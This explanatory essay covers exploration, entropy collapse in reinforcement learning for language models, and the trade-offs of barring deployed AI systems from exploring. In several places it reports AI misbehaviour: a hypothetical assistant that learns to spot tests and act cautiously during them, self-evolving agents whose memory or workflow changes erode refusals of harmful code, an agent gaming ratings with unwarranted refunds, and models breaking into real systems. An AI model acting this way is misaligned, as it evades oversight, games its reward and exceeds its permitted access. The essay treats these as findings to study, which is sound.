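Some drifting systems need no added noise. *Logarithmic Regret via Passive Change Detection in Piecewise-Stationary Self-Tuning Regulation*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, uses ordinary outputs to detect changes. In the classic form of self-tuning regulation, the objective doesn't penalize inputs, so the best *k* is *a*/*b*. A controller using *k* = 1 can't tell *a* = *b* = 1 from *a* = *b* = 2, but it doesn't need to, because *k* = 1 is best for both.

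### The crash of the X-15-3

Engineers often cite the X-15-3 rocket plane as a warning about adaptive control. It broke up in flight on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its adaptive controller, the MH-96, used a small oscillation in the loop to keep its feedback as strong as possible without causing large oscillations. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft with a model of the MH-96 and with a later type of adaptive controller designed using stability theory. After a severe loss of control effectiveness, the simulated aircraft became unstable with the MH-96 but not with the later design.

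The comparison suggests that it matters how a controller adapts and that its stability should be proven before flight. It is not evidence that the aircraft crashed for lack of probing, because the MH-96 already used an oscillation in its own loop as a continual test.

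## Does training with less exploration make AI systems fragile?

An adaptive controller like the MH-96 keeps adjusting itself in flight. Most AI systems learn mainly before release, on exercises or in simulators where a failed attempt does no harm. Their designers can therefore limit exploration during training, after it, or both, and the consequences may differ.

### Exploration in training and in use

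In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a training algorithm makes its more successful behaviour more likely. Exploration during training means varying these attempts to find out what earns reward. The trained system can also explore by gathering information during a task, as when a coding assistant runs an unfamiliar program before changing it.

A system can explore a lot during training and little afterwards, or the reverse. A game-playing program may try millions of strange moves in training and then always play the move it rates highest. Conversely, the agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained searched for goals even though they gave it no bonus for exploring.

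AI safety researchers made a similar distinction in an online debate about safe exploration and corrigibility, which is a system's openness to correction. They separated exploration across episodes, which the training algorithm controls, from exploration within an episode, or single attempt, which the system itself carries out. One worry was that a system with its own goal would explore only to serve that goal. For example, a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at every exit might learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. In a larger maze where the arrow is not at the exit, it might search skilfully for the arrow without ever checking which of the two its designers wanted. Another participant expected the distinction between the two kinds of exploration to fade as systems begin to learn continuously, without separate episodes.

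Most of the experimental evidence concerns the training process, and in particular how language models lose variety during reinforcement learning.

### Entropy and its collapse

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Policy entropy measures how widely the model spreads these probabilities. At a single position it is

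*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over all tokens, and researchers average it over many positions. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. With an entropy of zero, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a feedback loop in which training raises the probability of whatever worked, so the model tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes. Training then reinforces an even narrower range of behaviour.

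But some successes raise entropy. Suppose a model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, so the entropy of its answers is 0.33. If A is right and training raises its share to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. If B is right and its share rises to 20%, entropy rises to 0.50. Entropy falls overall when training mostly rewards answers that were already likely.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, turn this into a formula. For a small update in a simplified model, the change in entropy is approximately

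Δ*H* ≈ −η Cov(log *p*, *pA*),

where η is the learning rate and *A* is a token's advantage, meaning how much better than average the model does after choosing it. When they trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's favourite answer is usually right. A tiny share of tokens dominated it. At the first step, the top 0.02% had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

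### Trading entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in test scores. After 800 steps, both figures were above 90%. The test score *R* closely followed the curve

*R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*,

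where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the training data. The quantity e^*H* is roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing among. When entropy reaches zero, this number is 1 and the score has reached its ceiling, *b* − *a*. If entropy starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.05, the model has already made 92% of the gain that the formula allows. Using only the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues predicted the scores of one family of models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

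The curve alone doesn't prove that low entropy stops a model from improving. As a model learns the right answers, its answers also become less varied, so its scores and entropy both level off once there is little left to learn. A better test is to keep entropy high and see whether scores keep rising.

The standard way to do this, adding an entropy bonus to the reward, did not help. A bonus weight of 0.001 or less changed little, and a weight of 0.01 made entropy grow out of control. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model did no better than with other methods. Cui and colleagues then restrained only the few tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of each update, while KL-Cov penalises large changes to them. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The baseline, GRPO, is a widely used method that samples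 several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. Clip-higher is an earlier modification that lets the probability of rare tokens rise faster.

| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The larger model gained most on the hardest problems. With KL-Cov, its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 16.2% to 30.8%.

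So the ceiling that GRPO reached was not a fixed property of the model. But the level of entropy can't be the whole explanation, because the new methods also change which tokens the model learns from, and the plain bonus kept entropy steady without improving scores. Cui and colleagues also accept that their formula is not universal, because researchers using other models or training data have seen different patterns.

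### Retraining on a different task

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a narrowly trained model adapts less well in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, then continued training its best version on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks in simulated apps. They also trained in the opposite order, and repeated each order three times.

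Models trained with GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed, did significantly worse on the second task than models trained with DAPO or REPO-R, two methods that preserve entropy. DAPO uses the Clip-higher rule. REPO-R adds a correction to GRPO that gives more credit for rare successes and, on average, a smaller penalty for rare failures. The correction doubles in strength after each round with entropy below its starting level and halves after each round with entropy above it.

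This is good evidence that training with too little variety can make a model harder to retrain. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from entropy left over from the first task. REPO-R also beats GRPO when a model trains on only one task, so it may simply have been the better method for the second stage. Switching every model to the same method before the second task would test this.

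Petrenko and colleagues also found that some reported collapses in entropy may have been side effects of rounding. Methods such as GRPO and DAPO compare each token's new probability with its old one, and stop changing it once the ratio passes an upper or lower limit. Common training software rounds the logarithms of these probabilities to a 16-bit format, which makes the computed ratio too large on average. Training therefore stops too early when raising the probability of good tokens, and too late when lowering that of bad ones. When the researchers used a more precise format and corrected the rounding, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose instead of collapsing.

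Their best AppWorld scores, 79% and 71% on its two test sets, came from training a 32-billion-parameter model with RLOO, a simple method that has no special mechanism for preserving entropy. RLOO updates the model only once on each batch of attempts, whereas GRPO reuses each batch. It also lost much less entropy than GRPO, which lost nearly 90% during training. Models that kept more entropy during training tended to score higher, especially on AppWorld, but a difference that appeared only in the last few steps hardly mattered.

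*STARE* (2026) kept entropy from collapsing, holding it within a target range for thousands of training steps in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### Which variety disappears

A more recent comparison found no consistent link between entropy and performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models of two sizes on the same 8,000 mathematics problems with six different methods. The methods' ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy, and the accuracy ranking changed with model size and benchmark. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov, which is designed to keep entropy up, ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy.

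With Clip-Cov, the larger model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as the model began writing until it hit the length limit and stopped giving final answers in the required form. Yu and colleagues ran each method only once, so smaller differences could be due to chance. They also tested only mathematics and did not train the models on a second task.

They explain the mismatch by separating the variety in successful attempts from the variety in failed ones. If *s* is the probability of success, the entropy of a model's complete answers is

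*H* = *H*(success or failure) + *s* × *H*(successful answers) + (1 − *s*) × *H*(failed answers).

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using two methods equally often, and otherwise makes one of eight equally common mistakes. Its entropy is 2.08. If training removes all the mistakes and keeps both methods, entropy falls to 0.69, which does no harm. If training instead removes one correct method and leaves the mistakes as common as before, entropy falls only to 1.73, but the model has just one way left to solve the problem.

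In all 12 cases that Yu and colleagues compared, token entropy was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones. When they restricted the comparison to the same problems, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. But every trained model whose solution methods they could measure used a narrower range of correct methods than the original model. This narrowing could matter if conditions change, because a model with two methods can fall back on one if something blocks the other, much as a bird population with mixed nest heights coped better with altered floods. Yu and colleagues did not test this by blocking a method.

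### Earlier arguments for varied training

The idea that varied behaviour makes a trained system robust is older than these experiments. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), Eysenbach and Levine proved that an agent trained to maximise reward plus entropy also does well in the worst case over a particular set of changes to its rewards and to how its environment responds.

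A choice between two actions, worth 1.0 and 0.8, illustrates the result for rewards. An adversary knows the agent's policy but not its next choice. It can lower the two rewards by δ₁ and δ₂, provided that the average of e^δ₁ and e^δ₂ is at most 1, so it can lower one reward only by raising the other by more. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary can reduce its reward to about 0.31. If the agent takes the first action 55% of the time and the second 45%, its average reward can't fall below about 0.90. This mixture also maximises reward plus entropy.

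Choosing at random protects the agent in the proof because the adversary responds to its policy. A drought or a fungus doesn't respond to what a seed does, so a single seed in the earlier example gained nothing by choosing at random. The agent also learns nothing from varying its choices, so its behavior is closer to hedging than to exploring.

Later results with language models have been less encouraging. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), like the work of Cui and colleagues, describes entropy bonuses as very sensitive to their weight, and adds that they may mislead a model at critical moments.

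Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu made a different argument in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using an example that *Explore-Go* (2024) recounts. During training, an agent on a grid always starts in the top left corner, and its goal is in the top right. An agent that soon settles on the route along the top row learns little about the rest of the grid. If it starts a test in the bottom left corner, it may not know where to go. An agent that wandered more in training has already learned a route from there, so it doesn't have to explore during the test.

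The training agent in this example could have walked to the bottom left corner. Jiang and his co-authors extend the argument to places the agent could not have reached, if its neural network represents them similarly to places it knows. *Explore-Go* attributes part of the benefit to this kind of shared representation. Neither argument covers a world that changes after training so that the learned routes are wrong.

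Neural networks can also lose their ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (preprint 2023, published 2024), Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession. With standard methods, the networks became much worse at learning new tasks, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Continual backpropagation largely prevented this by repeatedly resetting a few selected units to random starting values while the rest of the network kept learning. More recent work, such as *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), looks for a theory that predicts the loss.

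This variation happens inside the learner. A network can reset some of its units without taking any risky action in the world, so designers could preserve its plasticity while forbidding it to explore.

### Measuring exploration errors

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, studied exploration by trained systems instead. Their agents move around a grid and see only which neighbouring cells are open. Some cells contain tasks, and an agent may have to complete certain tasks before others. It must complete a final task within a limited number of moves. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so the agent can't guess their order from general knowledge.

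The researchers measure errors from the agent's moves alone, without assuming that there is one best strategy. At each step, they list the useful destinations:

- If no task that the agent has found is ready to complete, it should explore, so the useful destinations are the unvisited cells it knows about.
- If the final task is ready, the only useful destination is that task.
- If another task is ready and there are still unvisited cells, both are useful.
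- If another task is ready and no unvisited cells remain, only ready tasks are useful.

A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful destination is an error. It counts as an exploration error, an exploitation error or both, depending on which destinations were useful.

This rule would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two destinations, because every step takes it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore add a second test for moves made since the agent last made progress. They calculate

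*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*,

where *c* is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, *e* counts how often it has used the same connection between cells beyond the second time, and *n* does the same for visits to a cell. When there are several useful destinations, any move that increases *S* is an error unless it makes progress. An agent that steps up from a cell, back, down and back again makes its first error on the fourth move, when it stands in the same cell for the third time.

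Park and colleagues tested 13 models that were available in early 2026. Exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success between models, and exploitation error for 0.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of a run Gemini kept visiting new cells, while Claude more often went straight to its destination through known cells. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 63% of runs without advice on strategy, in 80% when told to prioritise exploration, and in 50% when told to prioritise known tasks.

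Exploration errors therefore predict failure in this game, but partly because of how the game works. An agent can't complete a task that it hasn't found, and one that walks in circles collects errors while using up its moves. The 94.7% figure also comes from comparing whole models, and a stronger model may be better at exploring and at everything else.

Many of the errors seem to come from poor memory rather than reluctance to explore. Park and colleagues gave two models a running summary of the cells they had visited, those they could still visit, and the tasks that were ready. The models could have worked out everything in the summary from earlier observations. Exploration errors fell by more than four-fifths in both models, and success rates rose from 63% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 52% to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

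In one case, a change in exploration errors also came with no change in success. A small experiment replaced random task names with meaningful ones taken from cooking pasta. With the meaningful names, GPT-4.1 made fewer exploration errors and succeeded three times as often. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made more exploration errors, but its success rate stayed at 25%.

Other studies have found that language models explore badly, though not always too little. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models did worse than simple scripted strategies on every task. When searching for the highest point of a landscape, for example, they often settled on a minor peak early and used most of their remaining tries nearby. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a limited number of noisy simulated laboratory tests. Three of the models used most of their tests to recheck candidates they already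 favored. A list of untried candidates reduced the rechecking, and on real protein data it helped two of the models choose much better. A fourth model, on artificial data, relied too much on single readings and needed to recheck more, not try more candidates.

None of these three studies compares systems that differ only in how much they explored during training, so they don't show whether narrow training caused the errors.

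### When a mistake is final

Wrong answers are harmless in these training experiments. Cui and colleagues had a model write eight answers to each problem, and if seven were wrong, training made those seven less likely. A designer can therefore let a model explore freely in a simulator and still have it act cautiously in the world. But the model can learn about a danger this way only if the simulator includes it.

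Some common scores also reward variety because only the best of several tries counts, as in the study by Nishimori and colleagues. Pass@64 counts a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts is right. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each independent attempt would score 99.9%, but if a wrong answer were fatal, it would have only a 10% chance of surviving its first attempt. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the larger model did best on MATH500 with a single attempt when trained with DAPO, solving 77.2% of the problems. With 64 attempts, it solved 92.6% with DAPO but 94.8% and 94.0% with two other methods.

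Even the retraining experiment gave its models many harmless attempts at the new task. A released system with fixed parameters can't adapt that way until its developers retrain it. To test whether narrow training endangers such a system, researchers would have to take systems that perform equally well at first, change their surroundings without retraining them, and compare how many irreversible failures each one has.

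## What is gained and lost by forbidding deployed AI systems to explore?

A deployed system that can neither retrain itself nor try anything new depends on its usual behaviour staying safe. Suppose such a system runs a town's waterworks and always adds the dose of disinfectant that regulators approved. The water has been safe for years. Then a microbe that resists this dose gets into the reservoir. The routine sensors don't detect it, so the system's records look normal until people fall ill. An extra laboratory test would have revealed the microbe, but all earlier extra tests had found nothing, and the designers had barred the system from running them.

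The strongest form of the claim that restricting exploration makes AI systems fragile is that a system forbidden to try alternatives cannot find out that its safe behaviour has become unsafe. This is true only if ordinary operation doesn't reveal the danger in time and nobody else is looking for it. For example, the system wouldn't need to test the water if a health inspector tested it every day.

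Designers can restrict a deployed system (one in real use) in several ways. They can stop it from changing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. They can forbid it to try novel actions, such as a different dose, or to gather information, such as by running the extra test. They can also install the same system in every waterworks, which removes variety among systems. The fragility claim is much stronger for some of these restrictions than for others.

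### Trial without error

The case against forbidding exploration is older than modern AI. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked the rule that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against error. He argued that people learn by correcting mistakes, so fewer trials leave more errors undiscovered. He also argued that conceivable dangers are endless, and that a society that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it needs to respond to the one it missed. He quoted the economist Herbert Simon, who regarded waiting for all the facts before doing anything new as itself a form of experiment.

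Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts anticipation (preventing harm) with resilience (learning from harm and recovering from it). *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) identifies three premises behind the preference for resilience. The first is that people can never be certain what an action will do. The second is that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm, so a ban that prevents the harm also gives up the safety. The third, which Wildavsky calls the rule of sacrifice, is that a whole can adapt to new dangers only if its parts take risks.

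Wildavsky makes an exception where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. In *Risk and Safety*, he and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation works only if people know what the harm would be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. By this standard, designers should forbid the waterworks system from trying very low doses of disinfectant, because everyone knows what would happen. The resistant microbe is harder to plan for because nobody foresaw it.

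Short accepts that people must sometimes sample the unknown in small doses, but he doubts that resilience is nearly always better than anticipation. Public monitoring, a form of anticipation, has done much to improve health. Damage to the biosphere may pass a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. And an error often harms different people from the ones who benefit from its lesson.

The rule of sacrifice also limits how far the argument applies to a single AI system. The rule assumes that the whole survives when a part fails, as an economy survives a bankruptcy. One waterworks could try a new treatment and warn the others if the treatment failed, although its own customers would bear the risk. An AI system that controlled every waterworks would have no part that could fail without endangering the rest.

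### The argument for antifragile AI

Jin and Lee (2025) make a recent version of the claim in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*. "Antifragile" is the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that improve under stress. They argue from three premises: environments change, every model of the world is incomplete, and systems that face no new challenges can lose the ability to handle them. They conclude that passing a fixed set of safety tests before release can give developers false confidence. One of their examples is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model past its safeguards. New jailbreaks often appear within days of an update meant to stop them.

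They measure the danger by a robustness gap, which is the real value of the best policy minus the real value of the policy the agent thinks is best. Suppose an agent expects its chosen policy to be worth 100 and an alternative to be worth 95. In reality, the alternative is worth 90 and the chosen policy leads to a disaster worth −50, so the gap is 140. If the agent's model treats the disaster as impossible, more data from ordinary operation won't close the gap.

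Jin and Lee call such failures inevitable in complex systems, citing a theorem that covers any environment with at least three states and two steps. But the theorem proves only that one can construct false beliefs that make a disastrous policy look best, not that a particular system holds such beliefs. The premise about lost abilities is also weaker for a deployed model with fixed weights, which can't forget anything. The world around the model still changes, however, so its average gap can still grow over time, which would make it fragile under Jin and Lee's definition.

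Their remedy allows strict limits on deployed systems. They want stress tests to continue after release, preferably in simulations or small-scale settings where failures are recoverable, and they present these tests as a complement to ordinary safeguards. Their definition also covers the developers and researchers who update their picture of the world after each discovery. A developer could therefore do much of what they ask by testing a copy of the waterworks system in a simulator and replacing the deployed version if the copy fails. The town would be fragile only if nobody ran those tests, or if the simulator also left out the microbe.

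### What fixed weights preserve

The best argument for keeping weights fixed is that people then use the same system that was safety-tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. If they later train a new version, they can evaluate that too before anyone uses it.

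Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a serious failure. If its true failure rate in such situations were 0.1% or more, it would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all. If the model's weights are fixed, this evidence is equally valid a year later, provided that the tests still resemble real use. But if the model learns from its users and its failure rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a week, the rate will be more than half a percent after a year, and the original test result will not reflect the increase.

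The Initiative illustrates how this could happen with an imaginary coding assistant that keeps learning after release. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Users object, often for legitimate reasons, when it refuses a request, and it gradually learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Testing it continuously wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the tests would become part of what it learns from. If it then caused harm, investigators would struggle to tell whether the original training or the later learning was responsible.

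Possible safeguards include limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, logging what it has learned, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that maintain safe behaviour. The Initiative considers none of these fully developed.

A test of a model with fixed weights can still go out of date because users find a new jailbreak or connect the model to new equipment. A system can also explore while its weights are fixed. Rentschler and Roberts trained a language model that explored during each task using only the record in its memory. For weight updates, the fragility claim therefore holds mainly for dangers that do damage before developers can notice them and release a new version.

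### Agents that change themselves

Experiments with self-improving agents support the case for restriction and show that freezing the weights isn't enough. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that retrain themselves, store lessons in memory, build tools or reorganise their own workflow. It uses "misevolution" to mean that such changes lead to unintended harmful behaviour.

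In one experiment, a coding agent built on a model with 480 billion parameters worked through a set of software problems three times and saved the strategies it learned. In another, an automated search spent 20 rounds improving the sequence of steps that a different agent used to write code. Neither process changed any weights. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents to write harmful programs:

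| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The improved workflow, which looked harmless, produced three solutions and then selected from them. The selection step tended to favour more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful. Simple instructions helped only partly. Telling the first agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised its refusals to 66.9%, and reminding the second agent about safety during selection raised its refusals to 13.1%.

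Models that retrained themselves also became less safe, even when the training material they generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues tracked one model over 200 training steps and found that its safety declined gradually. Extra safety training raised one retrained model's safety test score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent's safety was stable for dozens of rounds. The agent then gave a refund in response to an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed.

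These results show that learning after release can undo safe behaviour, but the study didn't compare agents that explored more with agents that explored less. The refund agent may have explored too little. It learned from a rating it received during its ordinary work, and it could have tested the lesson by politely refusing the next unreasonable request and seeing how the customer responded.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes memory from learning in the weights because people can delete a harmful document from memory but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This is an advantage, since clearing the coding agent's memory would restore the agent that refused 99.4% of requests. But until someone clears it, an evaluation of the agent with an empty memory gives little evidence of how the agent in use behaves. To keep an evaluation valid, developers have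 to control memory, tools and workflow as well as weights.

### Novel actions and extra information

Forbidding novel actions makes a system fragile when its usual action may fail and nobody has tested a replacement. If the approved dose stops working, the waterworks system has no evidence about whether ultraviolet light would kill the microbe, and little time to find out. But the ban protects the town from a trial that poisons the water. The better choice depends on how often each danger would kill, as in the earlier example of a hidden change and a dangerous test.

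A designer might compromise by allowing an agent only trials it can recover from. The agent then has to know which trials those are. Shao and colleagues gave agents 371 software projects containing hidden malicious code and asked them to turn the projects into tools. The most careful of six models refused only 7.28% of the projects. When told to check first whether each project was safe, the same model refused 69.0%, but still let almost a third through.

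*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In some cases, the models treated the systems as simulated despite evidence that they were real. The models were pursuing an assigned task, so they were not exploring in the technical sense, but the incidents show that an agent can misjudge whether an action is recoverable.

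The most complete restriction is to build an AI system that doesn't act at all. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that current training methods may produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves, and that a safer alternative is a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. It could help human researchers and serve as a guardrail on AI systems that do act.

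An AI system forbidden to explore couldn't kill anyone with a badly chosen experiment of its own. But it would depend on passive observation and on experiments other people chose to run. If no data distinguished a healthy reservoir from one contaminated by a microbe, a better explanation of the existing data wouldn't reveal the microbe. The system could point out that its data can't rule out contamination and recommend a laboratory test. This would keep most of the benefit of exploration, as long as somebody was willing and allowed to run the test.

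The fragility claim is therefore strongest when designers forbid even low-risk information gathering. Testing a sample of water doesn't affect the supply, so banning the test prevents almost no harm and means losing a warning. Such losses can build up, as in the turn-off phenomenon in adaptive control. But a strong test signal can destabilise a machine, and scanning a stranger's computer network may itself be an intrusion. A sensible rule would treat tests differently depending on the damage they can do, instead of banning them all because they look wasteful.

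### Identical copies

If every town installs the same waterworks system, all the copies may fail to detect the same microbe. Wildavsky's own argument depends on avoiding this shared failure. He wanted to spread risks over different technologies, and Short stresses that backups protect a system only if they fail independently.

Models from different companies may be less independent than they seem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they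 came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case rejecting them was not a mistake.

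Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters removes only about 15% of the variance of the error if their errors correlate at 0.77, compared with about 53% at a correlation of 0.2.

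Similar answers are weaker evidence than shared errors, because models that write alike need not overlook the same danger, such as a contaminated reservoir. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave many models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Answers from different models had average cosine similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means that the numerical representations of their meaning point in the same direction. But answers to the same request are similar partly because they share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original answers passed that mark two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether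 the hivemind is real.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a kind of difference between models that predicts independent failure. They took open-ended answers from 38 models and measured how much better a program compressed two models' answers together than separately, after adjusting for how often each character code occurred. This measure detects shared patterns in how models arrange text. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, adjusting for wrong answers that nearly all models tend to choose.

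The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 on a scale of shared failure, where 0 means no more than expected and 1 is the maximum. The least similar pairs averaged 0.086, which is 48% lower. How much the answers differed in meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. A buyer who chooses models because they say different things may therefore gain little protection. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected. Tieman and Markou did not test whether combining such models makes a system more resilient.

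### When variety helps

Whether varied models reduce danger depends on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. Suppose ten towns each use an AI system with a 1% chance of failing when an unforeseen event occurs. If the systems are identical and face the same event, they have a 1% chance of all failing together. If they fail independently, the chance of all ten failing is negligible, but the chance of at least one failing is 9.6%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

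Variety therefore helps if the other nine towns can send clean water to the tenth. It makes matters worse if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster, for example if each system could release a deadly pathogen. A regulator would also have to evaluate ten systems instead of one, and might learn little about the others from finding a flaw in one.

Variety can also help when models check one another, since a second model catches an error only if it doesn't share it. But someone has to decide which model to believe. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The study attributes the vote's lower accuracy to correlated errors, because models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the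 time. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones can also be enough to make a majority vote less accurate than the best model.

An antibiotic selects for rare persister bacteria by killing the others, but a town that follows the majority of its AI systems would ignore the one unusual model that detects the microbe. To benefit from that model, the town would need a rule that one system's warning is enough to trigger a laboratory test, even when the other systems' results differ. The rule would cause more false alarms, but these would do little harm if the test is cheap and safe.

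Two other studies suggest that variety helps in particular settings. Models trained on model-written text can gradually lose quality, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that a more varied set of models reduces the problem. Its experiments kept the total data and computing budget fixed, so each model had less to learn from as the number of models grew. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets in which language-model agents received misleading information. Tracking error, which measures how far results stray from their target, was five to seven times as high as with random noise alone, because the agents failed at the same time.

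None of these studies measures how models respond to a danger that nobody foresaw. Models that make the same errors on known questions may also share blind spots, but two models that agree on exam questions could still respond differently to a new microbe. The claim that a lack of variety makes AI systems fragile is therefore plausible where a shared failure would be ruinous and people can tolerate separate failures.

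Individual buyers have little reason to provide that variety. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* points out that each buyer has an incentive to use the most capable model available, even if everyone would be safer with a mixture. A town that chose a weaker model for its waterworks to add variety would bear the extra risk itself, while much of the benefit would go to its neighbours.

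## Can exploration be made safe or handed to someone else?

An agent may be able to get information without making risky trials itself. For example, a town that bars its waterworks system from testing the water can have a laboratory do it. An agent can also ask a mentor, a trusted person or system that chooses or demonstrates an action. It can explore only where it can probably turn back, or leave the dangerous trials to a simulator or an expendable copy. All these methods rely on existing knowledge, which may go out of date in a changing world.

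### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that agents which never stop trying everything end up destroyed or incapacitated. They propose a safer agent called Mentee, which at each step either lets a mentor act or takes the action that its own beliefs recommend. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer.

Mentee begins with a probability for each world it considers possible and for each policy the mentor might have. It measures information by how far an observation shifts these probabilities. For example, if an agent knows nothing about how often an arm pays, one pull is worth 0.28 bits on average. After 50 successes and 50 failures, another pull is worth only about 0.007 bits. Mentee's probability of deferring is a weighted average, over all whole numbers *m*, of

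min(1, η*V*/*m*),

where *V* is the information it expects to gain by following the mentor for *m* steps, and η is a constant that the designer chooses. The average also includes the values of *V* from the previous *m* − 1 steps, so the mentor is likely to stay in control long enough to show something.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor falls to zero, and that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict what the mentor's policy would earn and switch to that policy if its own plan looks worse. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the proof assumes that Mentee considers the true world and the mentor's true policy possible from the start.

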